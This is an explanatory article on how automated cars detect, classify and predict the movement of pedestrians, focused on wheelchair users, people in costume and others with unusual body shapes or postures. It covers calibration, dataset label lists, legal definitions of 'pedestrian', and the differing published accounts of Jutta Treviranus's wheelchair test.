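# Wheelchair users, costumed people and other unusual human forms in pedestrian detection for automated cars

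## How an automated car recognises a person and predicts movement

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding people on foot in data from cameras or other sensors. In an automated car, the automated driving system does this as part of its job. This system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that learns what people look like from training data. These data are recorded street scenes in which someone has marked the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Most pedestrians in the recordings are walking upright, but many people on real streets use wheelchairs, lean over a bicycle or a loaded cart, wear costumes that hide the outline of the body, or lie on the ground, and the car must avoid them too.

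An automated car's response to a person depends on several steps, and one can fail while the others succeed. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, describes roughly this sequence: the car senses its surroundings, identifies what is there, predicts how the people and vehicles will move, plans its path, and then steers, accelerates or brakes.

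### From sensor readings to the brake

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman walks towards the kerb at 1.4 metres per second as a car approaches at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). She is 30 metres ahead of the car and 2.8 metres to the side of the strip of road it will drive over.

The car's cameras record colour and fine detail. Lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces, so the woman at the kerb appears as a small cluster of points in three-dimensional space. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), published by Waymo, which runs the best-known driverless taxis, calls this combination indispensable. Tesla is relying on cameras alone, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The choice of sensors may matter more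 for people of unusual shape than for her, since lidar points show that something solid is there even if the software can't identify it.

Detection uses these readings to determine that an object is present at a certain place. Classification assigns the object to a category. One network usually does both at once. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) used two such networks, one for camera images and one for lidar, each starting from 900 candidate objects. For every candidate, the network produces a three-dimensional box with a position, size and orientation, and a score for each class. Software then keeps only the boxes whose score clears a threshold. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 and went no higher because a stricter one risked leaving rare classes with no predictions. The car can therefore miss a person even when the network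 has proposed a box for them, if the box's score is too low.

Tracking links the boxes over time. At ten readings a second, the woman's box moves 14 centimetres between readings, and the software can work out her speed and heading from a series of these shifts.

Motion prediction uses that history to estimate where she will go. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, define the task as a function that takes observations of the last few seconds and returns probabilities for the next few. Because people change their minds, the output usually covers several possible futures. For example, it might give a 70% chance that she steps into the road and a 30% chance that she stops at the kerb. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists inputs including past positions and speeds, maps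 and traffic rules, and treats the prediction of vehicles and of pedestrians as separate branches of the field. Waymo (2020) said its software predicts that a vehicle will move differently from a cyclist or a pedestrian, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong forecast.

Most forecasting models never receive the camera image. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that researchers develop them on benchmarks that supply tracked histories and maps instead of raw sensor data. If the earlier steps have reduced the woman to a moving box with a label, how she turns her head or places her feet cannot influence the forecast. Wang and colleagues add that these benchmarks tend to assume flawless input from the earlier steps, which no real car provides.

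The last step is choosing how to respond. The car will cover the 30 metres in three seconds. If the woman keeps walking, she will have gone 4.2 metres by then and will be 1.4 metres inside the car's path. Braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it has room to yield. But if the software takes two more seconds to determine what she is doing, the car will be 10 metres away, and moderate braking will no longer stop it in time.

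### What end-to-end systems merge

This chain of separate steps best describes older systems. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that developers have been moving away from it because each module is optimised for its own measure of success, and each hand-over between modules can discard information the planner could have used.

In the narrowest sense, an "end-to-end" system is a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, without producing boxes or labels in between. Many recent systems don't fit that definition. UniAD, a research system that Guan and colleagues regard as a turning point, still has distinct steps for detection, tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy (which patches of space are full) and planning, but it combines them in a single design and trains them all to serve the final plan.

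Waymo's commercial fleet uses a related compromise. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar readings into a set of objects and learned numerical summaries of the scene, and another, built on a vision-language model, that interprets rare and complicated situations. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's own path, which a separate layer then checks. During training, corrections flow backwards through the whole network. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov argued that "end-to-end" in this sense refers to a way of training.

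Axios reported that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further towards using a single network to turn sensor data into steering. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standards. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and whether such systems can be safe enough is still an open question.

The system's design affects how easily a collision can be investigated. If the system represents objects explicitly, an engineer can look up whether it had a box for the pedestrian and what label the box carried. A network that goes directly from pixels to steering may hold no such record, which makes it hard to tell whether it missed the pedestrian or misjudged them.

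### Scores, confidence and calibration

A classifier does not produce the word "pedestrian". It produces a raw score for each class on its list, and a further step converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1. The usual conversion is the softmax function. If z₁ to z_K are the raw scores for K classes, then

confidence in class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. For the woman at the kerb, a classifier with three classes might give:

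| Class | Raw score | exp(score) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.86 |
| Cyclist | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.12 |
| Vehicle | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.03 |

(The last column adds up to 1 before rounding.) The system reports the largest value: pedestrian, with a confidence of 0.86.

The 0.86 shows how the person score compares with the scores for the other listed classes, which is much weaker evidence than being 86% sure that the object is a person. Softmax uses only the gaps between the raw scores, so −6, −8 and −9.5 also give 0.86, although all three are far lower. Because the results must sum to 1, softmax divides the full total among the listed classes even when the object belongs to none of them. Some detectors, including those in *Query2Uncertainty*, avoid this by converting each class's raw score z separately, with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). All the classes can then score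 low together, but they are not guaranteed to do so when the detector should be uncertain.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common family of networks can be highly confident about inputs quite unlike their training data. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its class scores change linearly with the input. Moving far enough from the training data in almost any direction leads into a region that never ends. There the gaps between the scores widen without limit and the confidence in one class approaches 1, even though there is no more evidence about what the object is. The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note, because it requires unbounded inputs and pixel values have a minimum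 and a maximum. It still shows that confidence need not fall as inputs become less like the training data. A score of 0.86 for a body unlike any in the training data means only that "pedestrian" scored higher than the other classes on the list.

Researchers can measure how far to trust these confidence scores. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) sorted predictions into bins by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. They found that networks of that period were more accurate than those of a decade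 earlier but worse calibrated, with confidence typically higher than accuracy. Training may partly explain this, because a network that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the raw scores by a constant, chosen using examples that were not part of the training. With a constant of 2, the woman's 0.86 drops to 0.65 and "pedestrian" still ranks highest. However, the constant suits the kind of data used to choose it and may not suit other kinds.

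Beemelmanns and colleagues tested detectors using a version of the calibration error that compares confidence with the share of detections that are correct. On ordinary street recordings, the error was 15.5% for their lidar detector and 8.6% for their camera detector. On artificially corrupted versions of the recordings, it rose to 22.5% and 13.0%. The best standard correction, fitted separately for each class, reduced the lidar detector's error to 1.9% on familiar data but left it at 7.1% on the corrupted data. These tests degraded the sensor readings but did not vary the people, so they are only indirect evidence of how detectors handle wheelchair users or people in costume.

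Averages can also hide poor calibration. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that meet new conditions, notes that miscalibration may differ from class to class. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged their results by class to stop the most common categories from dominating, but this does not reveal differences within a class. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 boxes "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.9, and 900 of them are correct, so its calibration is perfect overall. Ten of the boxes surround people in wheelchairs, and only four of those ten are correct. Of the other 990, 896 (90.5%) are correct, so the overall figure does not show that the detector is overconfident about wheelchair users.

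### The long tail

Wheelchair users, costumed people and people lying in the road belong to what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of object or event that are individually rare but not rare as a group. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, leaving some 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Scenes with pedestrians were one of the three largest groups in the resulting dataset, along with intersections and debris on the road.

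A small share of a very large distance still includes many encounters. But those 2,000 miles contain many different kinds of unusual cases, with perhaps only a handful of examples of each, which gives a system little to learn from. The search rules also relied on labels from software that detected and tracked objects, so the search could easily miss a person whom that software had overlooked, unless someone happened to add the scene by hand. More driving helps, but the International Transport Forum considers it nearly impossible to assemble a dataset with every situation a car will meet.

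### Four kinds of failure

When an automated car mishandles an encounter with a person, the fault can lie at four different points. The examples are invented.

- The person is not detected: a man crouches beside a parked van to tie his shoe, and the software has no box for him.
- The person is detected but misclassified: a woman carries a mattress on her head, and the box around her is in the right place with the label "vehicle".
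- The person is classified correctly but predicted wrongly: the software labels a jogger a pedestrian and expects him to continue along the pavement, and he turns into the road.
- The person is predicted correctly but the car responds badly: the forecast has an elderly man taking eight seconds to cross, and the car stops for him, then pulls away after five.

In real cases, an early error tends to produce later ones. The car may predict the movement of the woman with the mattress as if she were a vehicle, and may then brake too late. Finding the first error is useful because better braking will not correct a wrong label. Some errors do no harm. A car that stops for anything solid in its path, through what engineers call class-agnostic obstacle detection, can avoid hitting a person it has mislabelled. Whether a label is wrong depends on the written definitions behind it, which do not always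 agree on how to separate pedestrians from cyclists or vehicles. A box that the software drops for low confidence counts as a detection failure, even though the network proposed it, because no later step can use it.

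## Who counts as a pedestrian in traffic law and in driving datasets

Legislators define "pedestrian" to settle who may use the pavement and whom drivers must let cross. Dataset makers define it so that annotators, who draw and label boxes on recorded street scenes, classify people consistently. An automated car learns from the annotators' labels but must follow the legislators' rules. Both definitions include someone walking along a pavement, but they differ on people on wheels.

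### Traffic law

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), or Vienna Convention, sets common traffic rules for the countries that have joined it. The 27 definitions in the first article of the 1968 text include "lane" and "semi-trailer" but not "pedestrian". The missing definition matters because drivers owe pedestrians particular duties, such as approaching a crossing without signals slowly enough not to endanger them, and stopping if necessary.

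Article 20 of the treaty, on pedestrians, has a special rule about which side of the road people pushing a bicycle should keep to. It also lets pedestrians "pushing or carrying bulky objects" leave the pavement for the road. Someone pushing a bicycle or a loaded cart is therefore a pedestrian. Wheelchair users appear in Article 26, which permits them to use pavements if they propel their chairs themselves or move at a walking pace. Since Article 20 already directs pedestrians to the pavement, this separate permission suggests that the drafters did not think of wheelchair users as pedestrians. The treaty defines a "cycle" as a vehicle with at least two wheels, powered only by the muscles of the people on it. Read literally, this includes a hand-propelled wheelchair, though the drafters can hardly have meant it to.

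European states closed most of the gap with a supplement in 1971, printed in the Dutch government's treaty series as *European Agreement supplementing the Convention on Road Traffic* (Tractatenblad, 1974). Under its added paragraph, people who push a pram, a wheelchair, a bicycle or any other small engineless vehicle "shall be treated as pedestrians". The same applies to disabled people in wheelchairs, again only if they propel the chair themselves or go at walking pace. The rule therefore excludes people in powered chairs moving faster than that. It also doesn't cover a baby in a pram, only the person pushing it.

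Each US state writes its own traffic law, often starting from a model, the Uniform Vehicle Code, which traditionally defines a pedestrian as "any person afoot". The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (1949) uses the same words. They cover anyone on foot pushing a bicycle or a pram, but do not obviously cover a person in a wheelchair. In 2018 Michigan added people with a mobility disability who use a power-driven device. Read literally, the amended definition includes people in powered wheelchairs but not those in hand-propelled ones, though a court would probably not read it that way.

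California's longer definition, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), covers anyone afoot or using "a means of conveyance propelled by human power other than a bicycle", which includes hand-propelled wheelchairs and skateboards. A person operating a "self-propelled" wheelchair, which here must mean a motorised one, counts as a pedestrian only if a physical disability leaves them "otherwise unable to move about as a pedestrian". Two people in identical powered chairs can therefore have different legal status because of a medical fact that no camera or lidar can detect. Counsel Stack's *California § 467* (2026) gives the same wording for the current code. By contrast, Legalfina's *Section § 21949* reproduces a policy declaration by the state legislature that counts travel by "foot, wheelchair, walker, or stroller" as pedestrian travel, without a medical requirement.

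The City of Portland (2002) instead listed cases that count as pedestrians in its code. The list includes a person operating a pushcart, a person on roller skates or in a wheelchair, a baby in a carriage, a person on a bicycle with wheels under 14 inches across, and a catch-all for "a similar non-motorized vehicle".

None of these definitions mentions clothing, so a person walking in costume is a pedestrian under all of them. They don't mention people lying in the road either. Someone who has collapsed on a crossing is not "afoot" in the ordinary sense, so the law would protect them only if a court read the word broadly.

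### The label lists

A label taxonomy is the list of categories, with written definitions, that annotators use. The nuScenes dataset has one of the most influential, and according to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), the dataset now serves as a benchmark for comparing driving models. Its annotators sorted objects into 23 classes, seven of them for people on foot or on small devices.

The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) shows how the 23 classes were then reduced to ten for the dataset's public detection challenge. The counts below come from *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset.

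| nuScenes class | Boxes | Share of all boxes | In the detection challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 17.86% | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 0.79% | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.18% | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 0.09% | Dropped |
| Police officer | 727 | 0.06% | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 0.04% | Dropped |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | 0.03% | Dropped |

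Wheelchairs account for about one in 440 of these boxes. Because annotators labelled the scenes twice a second, 503 boxes amount to little more than four minutes of one wheelchair user in view. (*X World* (2021) described people with disabilities as entirely absent from large datasets, which is only a slight exaggeration.)

The stated rule was to merge similar classes and remove those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Among the pedestrian classes, only adults had enough annotations to be kept on count alone. Police officers had fewer annotations than strollers but were kept because someone judged them similar enough to other pedestrians. The same judgement could have been made about wheelchair users, whose class is already under "human.pedestrian" in the full taxonomy.

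Dropping a class can do more harm than just leaving it untested. The challenge's scoring ignores bicycle racks, but the supplement mentions no such exemption for wheelchairs. Without one, a "pedestrian" box around a wheelchair user counts as a false alarm because it matches no scored label. A network trained on the ten remaining classes may also learn to treat wheelchair users as background, since no label marks them as people.

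In *Argoverse 2*, Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) set out to fix this. They complained that earlier datasets made it impossible to evaluate the detection of strollers and wheelchairs, and they chose crowded and unusual scenes to collect more rare objects. py123d's *Argoverse 2*, the documentation of a software library for driving data, lists wheelchairs, strollers, "wheeled devices" and the people riding them separately. Of the dataset's 30 categories, 26 have at least 6,000 boxes. Objects are labelled ten times a second, so 6,000 boxes are equivalent to ten minutes of one object in view, and the increase from 503 boxes is smaller than it looks. Researchers can use Argoverse 2 to train a detector to recognise wheelchairs, but its companion dataset for motion prediction has only five types of moving actor. Wheelchair users are not one of them, so the forecasting data do not separate their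 movement from that of other actors.

At the other extreme, the Waymo Open Dataset labels each box as vehicle, pedestrian, sign, cyclist or unknown, according to py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*. Waymo also offers a finer list of 23 classes for individual lidar points, with separate entries for bicyclists and motorcyclists but none for wheelchairs or strollers. Wheelchair users must fall under a broader class, and the list does not specify which. Researchers therefore cannot use these labels alone to measure how often a detector misses wheelchair users.

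*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) added boxes around people in 5,000 images of mostly German streets, taken from *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), and divided about 35,000 people into four groups by posture. Pedestrians, who walk, run or stand, make up 83%, riders of bicycles and motorbikes 10%, sitting people 5%, and "other" people in unusual postures, such as stretching, roughly 2%. Under this scheme, a man pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, a woman in a wheelchair is a sitting person, and someone lying in the road is presumably an "other". A pram belongs to none of these groups, and Cityscapes puts it in a leftover class with luggage, animals and movable bins.

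None of the four datasets has a category for people in costume. The closest rule is in CityPersons, where annotators mark mannequins, statues and people on posters as "ignore" regions but must decide for themselves whether a figure in a full-body costume is a real person.

### Box proportions and what a detector gains by finding someone

The annotators of CityPersons did not draw boxes freely. For each pedestrian or rider, they drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software generated a box around it with a fixed proportion:

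width = 0.41 × height

A person 1.7 metres tall gets a box 0.70 metres wide, whether their legs are together or in mid-stride. This convention helps because boxes fitted to a walker's stride change width from one image to the next, and boxes fitted to the visible part of a body shift whenever a parked car hides the legs. The *CityPersons* supplement compares detectors trained on visible-part boxes with detectors trained on fixed-proportion boxes. It reports the miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find, averaged over several levels of false alarms. With fixed-proportion boxes, the miss rate fell from 22.5% to 15.1% on CityPersons and from 37.5% to 26.9% on an older benchmark, Caltech. Some of the gain probably comes from training on boxes of the same shape as those in the test.

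The formula assumes an upright body. Suppose a wheelchair user seen from the side is 1.3 metres high and 1.1 metres long. A box of that height with the standard proportion would be 0.53 metres wide and cover 48% of a box drawn around her and her chair. Benchmarks commonly count a detection as correct only if the detected and labelled boxes share at least half of the total area they cover, so the narrower box would just fail even if it were perfectly centred. For a man lying across the road, 1.7 metres long and 0.4 metres high, the standard box would be 0.16 metres wide and the overlap about 10%.

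Zhang and colleagues recognised that the formula would not work for sitting and "other" people, so they drew a box around only the visible part of each. They also left both groups out of the scoring, so neither detecting nor missing a sitting person affects the result. The validation images contain 3,938 people, of whom about 200 should be sitting if the overall share holds. A detector gets the same score whether it finds all 200 or none, so a team competing for a better score has no reason to improve detection of seated people. In training, the detectors learned from upright pedestrians and did not use seated people as examples of either people or background. This is at least more lenient than nuScenes' treatment of wheelchairs, because finding a seated person does not count against the detector.

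Other dataset makers have moved away from boxes with a fixed width-to-height ratio. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) rejects the fixed ratio because pedestrians' proportions vary widely, and *CrowdHuman* (2018) rejects it to allow for different poses. *WiderPerson* (2019) keeps a ratio of 0.41 for ordinary pedestrians and riders but lets annotators draw boxes of any shape around people in unusual poses. These freely drawn boxes help seated people only if the scoring also counts them.

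### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in a 1945 essay, "Verifiability", that most everyday words cannot be defined carefully enough to prevent disagreements like these. He imagined an animal that looked like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. No existing rule settles whether it is a cat, and adding one would not settle the next unforeseen case. Waismann called this property open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. A vague word such as "heap" has a blurred boundary, which a more exact rule can sharpen, as Portland's 14-inch rule does for small bicycles. Even a word with sharp boundaries still has open texture, because nobody can list every situation in advance.

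The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. His 1958 example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but its wording does not settle whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that in such cases a judge has to make a choice that the rule does not determine. Lon Fuller replied that even the easy cases depend on the rule's purpose. A truck is certainly a vehicle, but if local people wanted to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, it would not be obvious that the rule forbids it.

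Annotators often face Hart's problem of deciding whether a general term covers a borderline case. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) describe several attempts to separate pedestrians from riders. If riders are people riding a bicycle or scooter, someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, but it is unclear how to label a cyclist sitting on the saddle at a red light. A widely used rule counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian, but annotators cannot apply it when a parked car hides the person's feet. Schwirten and colleagues conclude that no finite set of rules will cover every case, and that a longer guide causes errors of its own because annotators cannot remember it all. Some labels are also simply wrong. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* reports a scooter rider in the EuroCity Persons data who is labelled as a pedestrian,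 while the scooter is not labelled at all.

Schwirten and colleagues also measured the disagreement. Their question was whether a figure is a human being, and annotators could answer yes, no or "can't tell". The ambiguity score is

α = (1 − γ) + γ × (1 − 2 × |y − ½|)

where y is the share of "yes" among the definite answers and γ is the share of all answers that are definite. (This is a rearranged form of their formula.) Ten "yes" answers give 0 and an even split gives 1. Six "yes", two "no" and two "can't tell" give 0.6. Using a model to estimate how annotators would answer, they removed every figure scoring 0.65 or more from the training data. The detector then raised fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer people, most noticeably those partly hidden behind something. The lost examples were mostly of hidden people, but the method would also discard a person in a costume so complete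 that annotators disagree about whether anyone is inside.

Software that works from written definitions also labels these categories poorly. *AutoExpert* (2025) describes an attempt to label nuScenes automatically from its annotation guidelines, using a detector that searches for objects matching a text phrase. With the original class names, the detector scored 0.0 out of 100 for "personal-mobility" and 0.8 for "child". Extra training and clearer wording, such as "small kick scooter", raised the scores to only 9.4 and 3.5.

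One example shows how much of the disagreement comes from open texture, meaning that the definitions leave some cases unsettled. Suppose a woman who has a mobility disability but can walk a few steps rides a powered wheelchair along the edge of a road at 10 km/h, with both feet on the footrest. The table adds another dataset, *InfraParis* (2023), whose "person" class includes people sitting on chairs and whose "rider" class covers anyone using a device to travel.

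| Definition | Her status |
|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1968 text | Undefined, with no right to the pavement at that speed |
| European Agreement | Not treated as a pedestrian until she slows to walking pace |
| Michigan | Pedestrian |
| California | Depends on whether a few steps count as moving about |
| Portland | Pedestrian |
| *nuScenes* | Wheelchair, dropped from the challenge |
| Argoverse 2 | Wheelchair |
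| Waymo Open Dataset | Unsettled by the list |
| CityPersons | Sitting person, ignored in scoring |
| *InfraParis* | Fits both "person" and "rider" |
| One-foot rule | Rider |

Few of these problems are open texture in Waismann's sense. Portland and the one-foot rule give clear but conflicting answers. "Walking pace" is vague, but a speed limit would fix that. InfraParis has two overlapping definitions, and the overlap matters because only "person" has boxes for detection. One more sentence would separate the definitions.

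Open texture, the idea that no definition can anticipate every case, is a better explanation of why the legal definitions keep needing repair. Michigan defined a pedestrian as "any person afoot" for almost seventy years before legislators added powered devices, and the California Highway Patrol (2026) notes that the variety of personal transport grows every year. Open texture cannot explain why wheelchair users are missing from the nuScenes challenge, because the dataset's developers foresaw wheelchairs. They created a class for them and counted 503 boxes, then left the class out of the challenge.

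### The engineer's reply

An engineer could object that a car does not need the true meaning of "pedestrian", only a label that lets it drive safely. Like Fuller, the engineer settles hard cases by asking what the category is for. Dataset makers often reason this way. *PALIN* (2026), a dataset of lidar and near-infrared recordings, defines its categories so that annotators will consistently label vehicles that look alike or have similar uses.

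A car cannot use California's medical test to decide who is a pedestrian, but it doesn't need to when deciding whether to yield. It can give way to everyone who might be a pedestrian, though it will occasionally stop unnecessarily. Grouping police officers and children under "pedestrian" is defensible for the same purpose, since a car should not hit any of them.

Labelling a wheelchair user as a pedestrian can mislead a car's prediction of how she will move. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and bicycles 4. A woman in a powered wheelchair might travel at 2.8, about twice the walking average. If she turns towards the road from 2.8 metres outside the car's path, she will reach it in one second, but a forecast based on the average pedestrian would put her there after more than two. Tracking will soon reveal her real speed, so the label matters most when the car has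 only just detected her or when she starts from rest. A consistent label can also be of little use for prediction. *SearchAD* (2026), a collection of rare street images, labels both empty and occupied wheelchairs "wheelchair", although only an occupied one is likely to start crossing the road. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset about mobility aids, avoids this problem by labelling a person seated in a wheelchair differently from a person pushing an empty one.

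The reply cannot justify dropping a class or ignoring it in scoring. A label supports safe driving only if the detector is trained on it and someone checks whether the detector learned it. Merging wheelchair users into the pedestrian class would train the detector to treat them as people, but their results would be averaged with those of all other pedestrians, which would hide how well it detects them.

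*CAR* (2021), a set of extra labels for the Cityscapes images, counts everyone on foot or on a small device as a pedestrian and uses separate attributes to record whether the person is sitting, lying down, pushing something or using a vehicle such as a wheelchair. A car could yield based on the main label alone, while a tester could use the attributes to count how many seated people the detector missed. In this version, the attribute for using a vehicle groups wheelchairs with bicycles and scooters, so a tester interested in wheelchairs would need a finer label.

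## The wheelchair user who moves backward

A car trained on thousands of correctly labelled wheelchairs can still mispredict how one wheelchair user will move. Disability advocates often illustrate this with a friend of Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. Treviranus (2017) calls him Adam in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*. He has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, craning his neck to see where he is going. He is faster than most pedestrians, and his path can look erratic. At intersections, well-meaning strangers sometimes assume that he is confused or drunk, turn his chair around and push him back to the pavement. His speech is also affected, so he struggles to explain that he meant to cross.

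In later talks, Treviranus described showing a capture of her friend to several machine-learning models designed to guide automated cars through intersections. Every model's decision was to proceed, which on a real street would have meant hitting her friend. The developers told her that the models needed more data about people in wheelchairs. When she tested the improved models, they made the same decision with greater confidence.

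If this is right, adding the missing data can make a car more dangerous. But the evidence is one researcher's recollection, and the published versions of it differ on what went wrong.

### The accounts in order

The 2017 article does not report a test. In it, Treviranus predicts that Adam will be in danger if developers carry on as they are. She also announces a "race to the edge", starting that October, in which universities and colleges would give machine-learning developers secret tests of unusual cases and publish the results. In her later accounts, she does not connect the wheelchair test with this challenge.

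Her essay "Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better", published on Medium on 31 October 2018, is the earliest account of the test that later writers cite. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) cites her work from that year for an experiment in which a simulated car "consistently collided" with a person moving backwards in a wheelchair.

In the same month, 40 researchers, practitioners and disability advocates met to discuss fairness in AI. In *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) report that one participant (presumably Treviranus, a co-author of the paper) described a friend who uses their feet to travel backwards in a wheelchair. Trewin and colleagues argue in this passage that cars must be able to recognise such people, but they do not mention there any tests of whether cars can.

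In *We Count*, a talk from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, Treviranus describes both rounds of testing and dates the first to 2015. She says the result occurred because the added data gave the models confidence "that people in wheelchairs move forward".

Moura (2022) tells the story differently in *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund. In this version, a researcher tested one model, which failed to recognise her friend as a person and indicated that the car should proceed. Moura repeats the developers' promise that more images would help but does not describe a second test.

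The most recent account is a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026). Treviranus now dates the test to 2013 and says that "our Ministry of Transportation" had asked her centre to try the systems. She says some developers had oversampled the wheelchair data, meaning they showed their models such examples more often than they occur. She also says that other people's retellings have not always been accurate.

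| Account | Test | Fault | After more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treviranus, 2017 article | None | People and machines may misunderstand him | Not applicable |
| Trewin and colleagues, 2019 | None | A car might not recognise the friend | Not applicable |
| Treviranus, pandemic talk | Several models, 2015 | Wrong direction of travel | Same decision, greater confidence |
| Moura, 2022 | One model | Friend not recognised as a person | Not mentioned |
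| AFB, undated | One simulated car | Collisions, with no cause given | Not mentioned |
| This is HCD, 2026 | Several systems, 2013 | Wrong direction of travel | Same decision, greater confidence |

Some of the differences matter little, such as the friend being "he" in 2017 and "she" in the recent interview. That change could reflect a wish for privacy, a slip or a second friend. The difference between the two dates matters more, because machine vision changed quickly in those years. Both dates fall before the 2017 article, so it is odd that the article, which is about this danger, leaves out the test.

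### Which step failed

Moura describes a failure to recognise a person, whereas Treviranus describes a wrong prediction about where that person would go. The developers' advice to add more pictures of wheelchairs is sensible if a model has never learned what a wheelchair looks like. But if the model recognises the wheelchair and predicts that it will roll the way it faces, more pictures of wheelchairs doing that will reinforce the prediction.

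Treviranus ran the test, so her version is the better guide to what she believes happened, but what she observed doesn't establish her explanation. In the This is HCD interview, she says the systems decided whether a car should proceed, stop or turn. A wrong forecast of her friend's direction would explain a decision to proceed, but so would failing to detect the friend at all, labelling her as an object that would stay put, or predicting her path correctly and then misjudging the gap. Telling these apart would require the system's intermediate outputs, and neither of Treviranus's accounts mentions any.

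She also does not name the models, their developers or the data. She does not give the number of trials or the confidence values from either round, so the increase could have been from 0.70 to 0.71 or from 0.70 to 0.99. She does not say whether the confidence was in the friend's direction, the label or the decision to drive on. Guo and colleagues found that further training can raise a network's confidence without making it more accurate, so the improved models might have been more confident about everyone at the intersection, wheelchair users or not.

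The word "capture" is ambiguous because it could mean a single image or a video. A single image would show which way the friend was facing but not which way she was moving, so a model could only predict her direction from how wheelchairs usually move. A video would show her actual movement.

### How more data could harden a wrong belief

The effect Treviranus describes is plausible, and the arithmetic below shows how it could arise. The numbers are invented, and a real neural network does not count wheelchairs this way.

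A woman in a wheelchair is at the kerb with her back to the road, 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Moving forwards will take her away from the road, but moving backwards will take her into the car's path.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a pattern will continue. If something has happened s times in n cases, the estimated probability that it will happen next time is

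(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as starting with one imaginary example of each outcome, so that the estimate never reaches 0 or 1. Suppose a model was trained on ten wheelchairs, all moving the way they faced. It gives a probability of 11/12 that the woman will move the way she faces, or odds of 11 to 1. A model trained on 998 such wheelchairs gives 999/1000, or odds of 999 to 1.

The woman now starts moving backwards. The car takes ten frames a second, and each one shows her a little nearer to the road. A single frame is weak evidence because measurements of her position always vary slightly. Suppose each frame is five times as likely if she is moving backwards as if she is moving forwards. By Bayes' theorem, each frame then divides by five the odds that she is moving forwards.

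| Frames of backward motion | Odds for facing motion, 10 wheelchairs seen | Odds for facing motion, 998 seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 to 1 | 999 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.44 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.09 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.004 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |

The first model corrects its output after two frames and the second after five. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.39 metres per frame, so it travels 2.8 metres before the first model's correction and 6.9 metres before the second's. The extra data therefore increases the distance travelled before the correction by 4.2 metres.

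Moderate braking, at 4 metres per second squared, takes another 24.1 metres. The car stops about 3 metres short of the woman with the first model, but with the second it reaches her at about 10 km/h unless it brakes harder.

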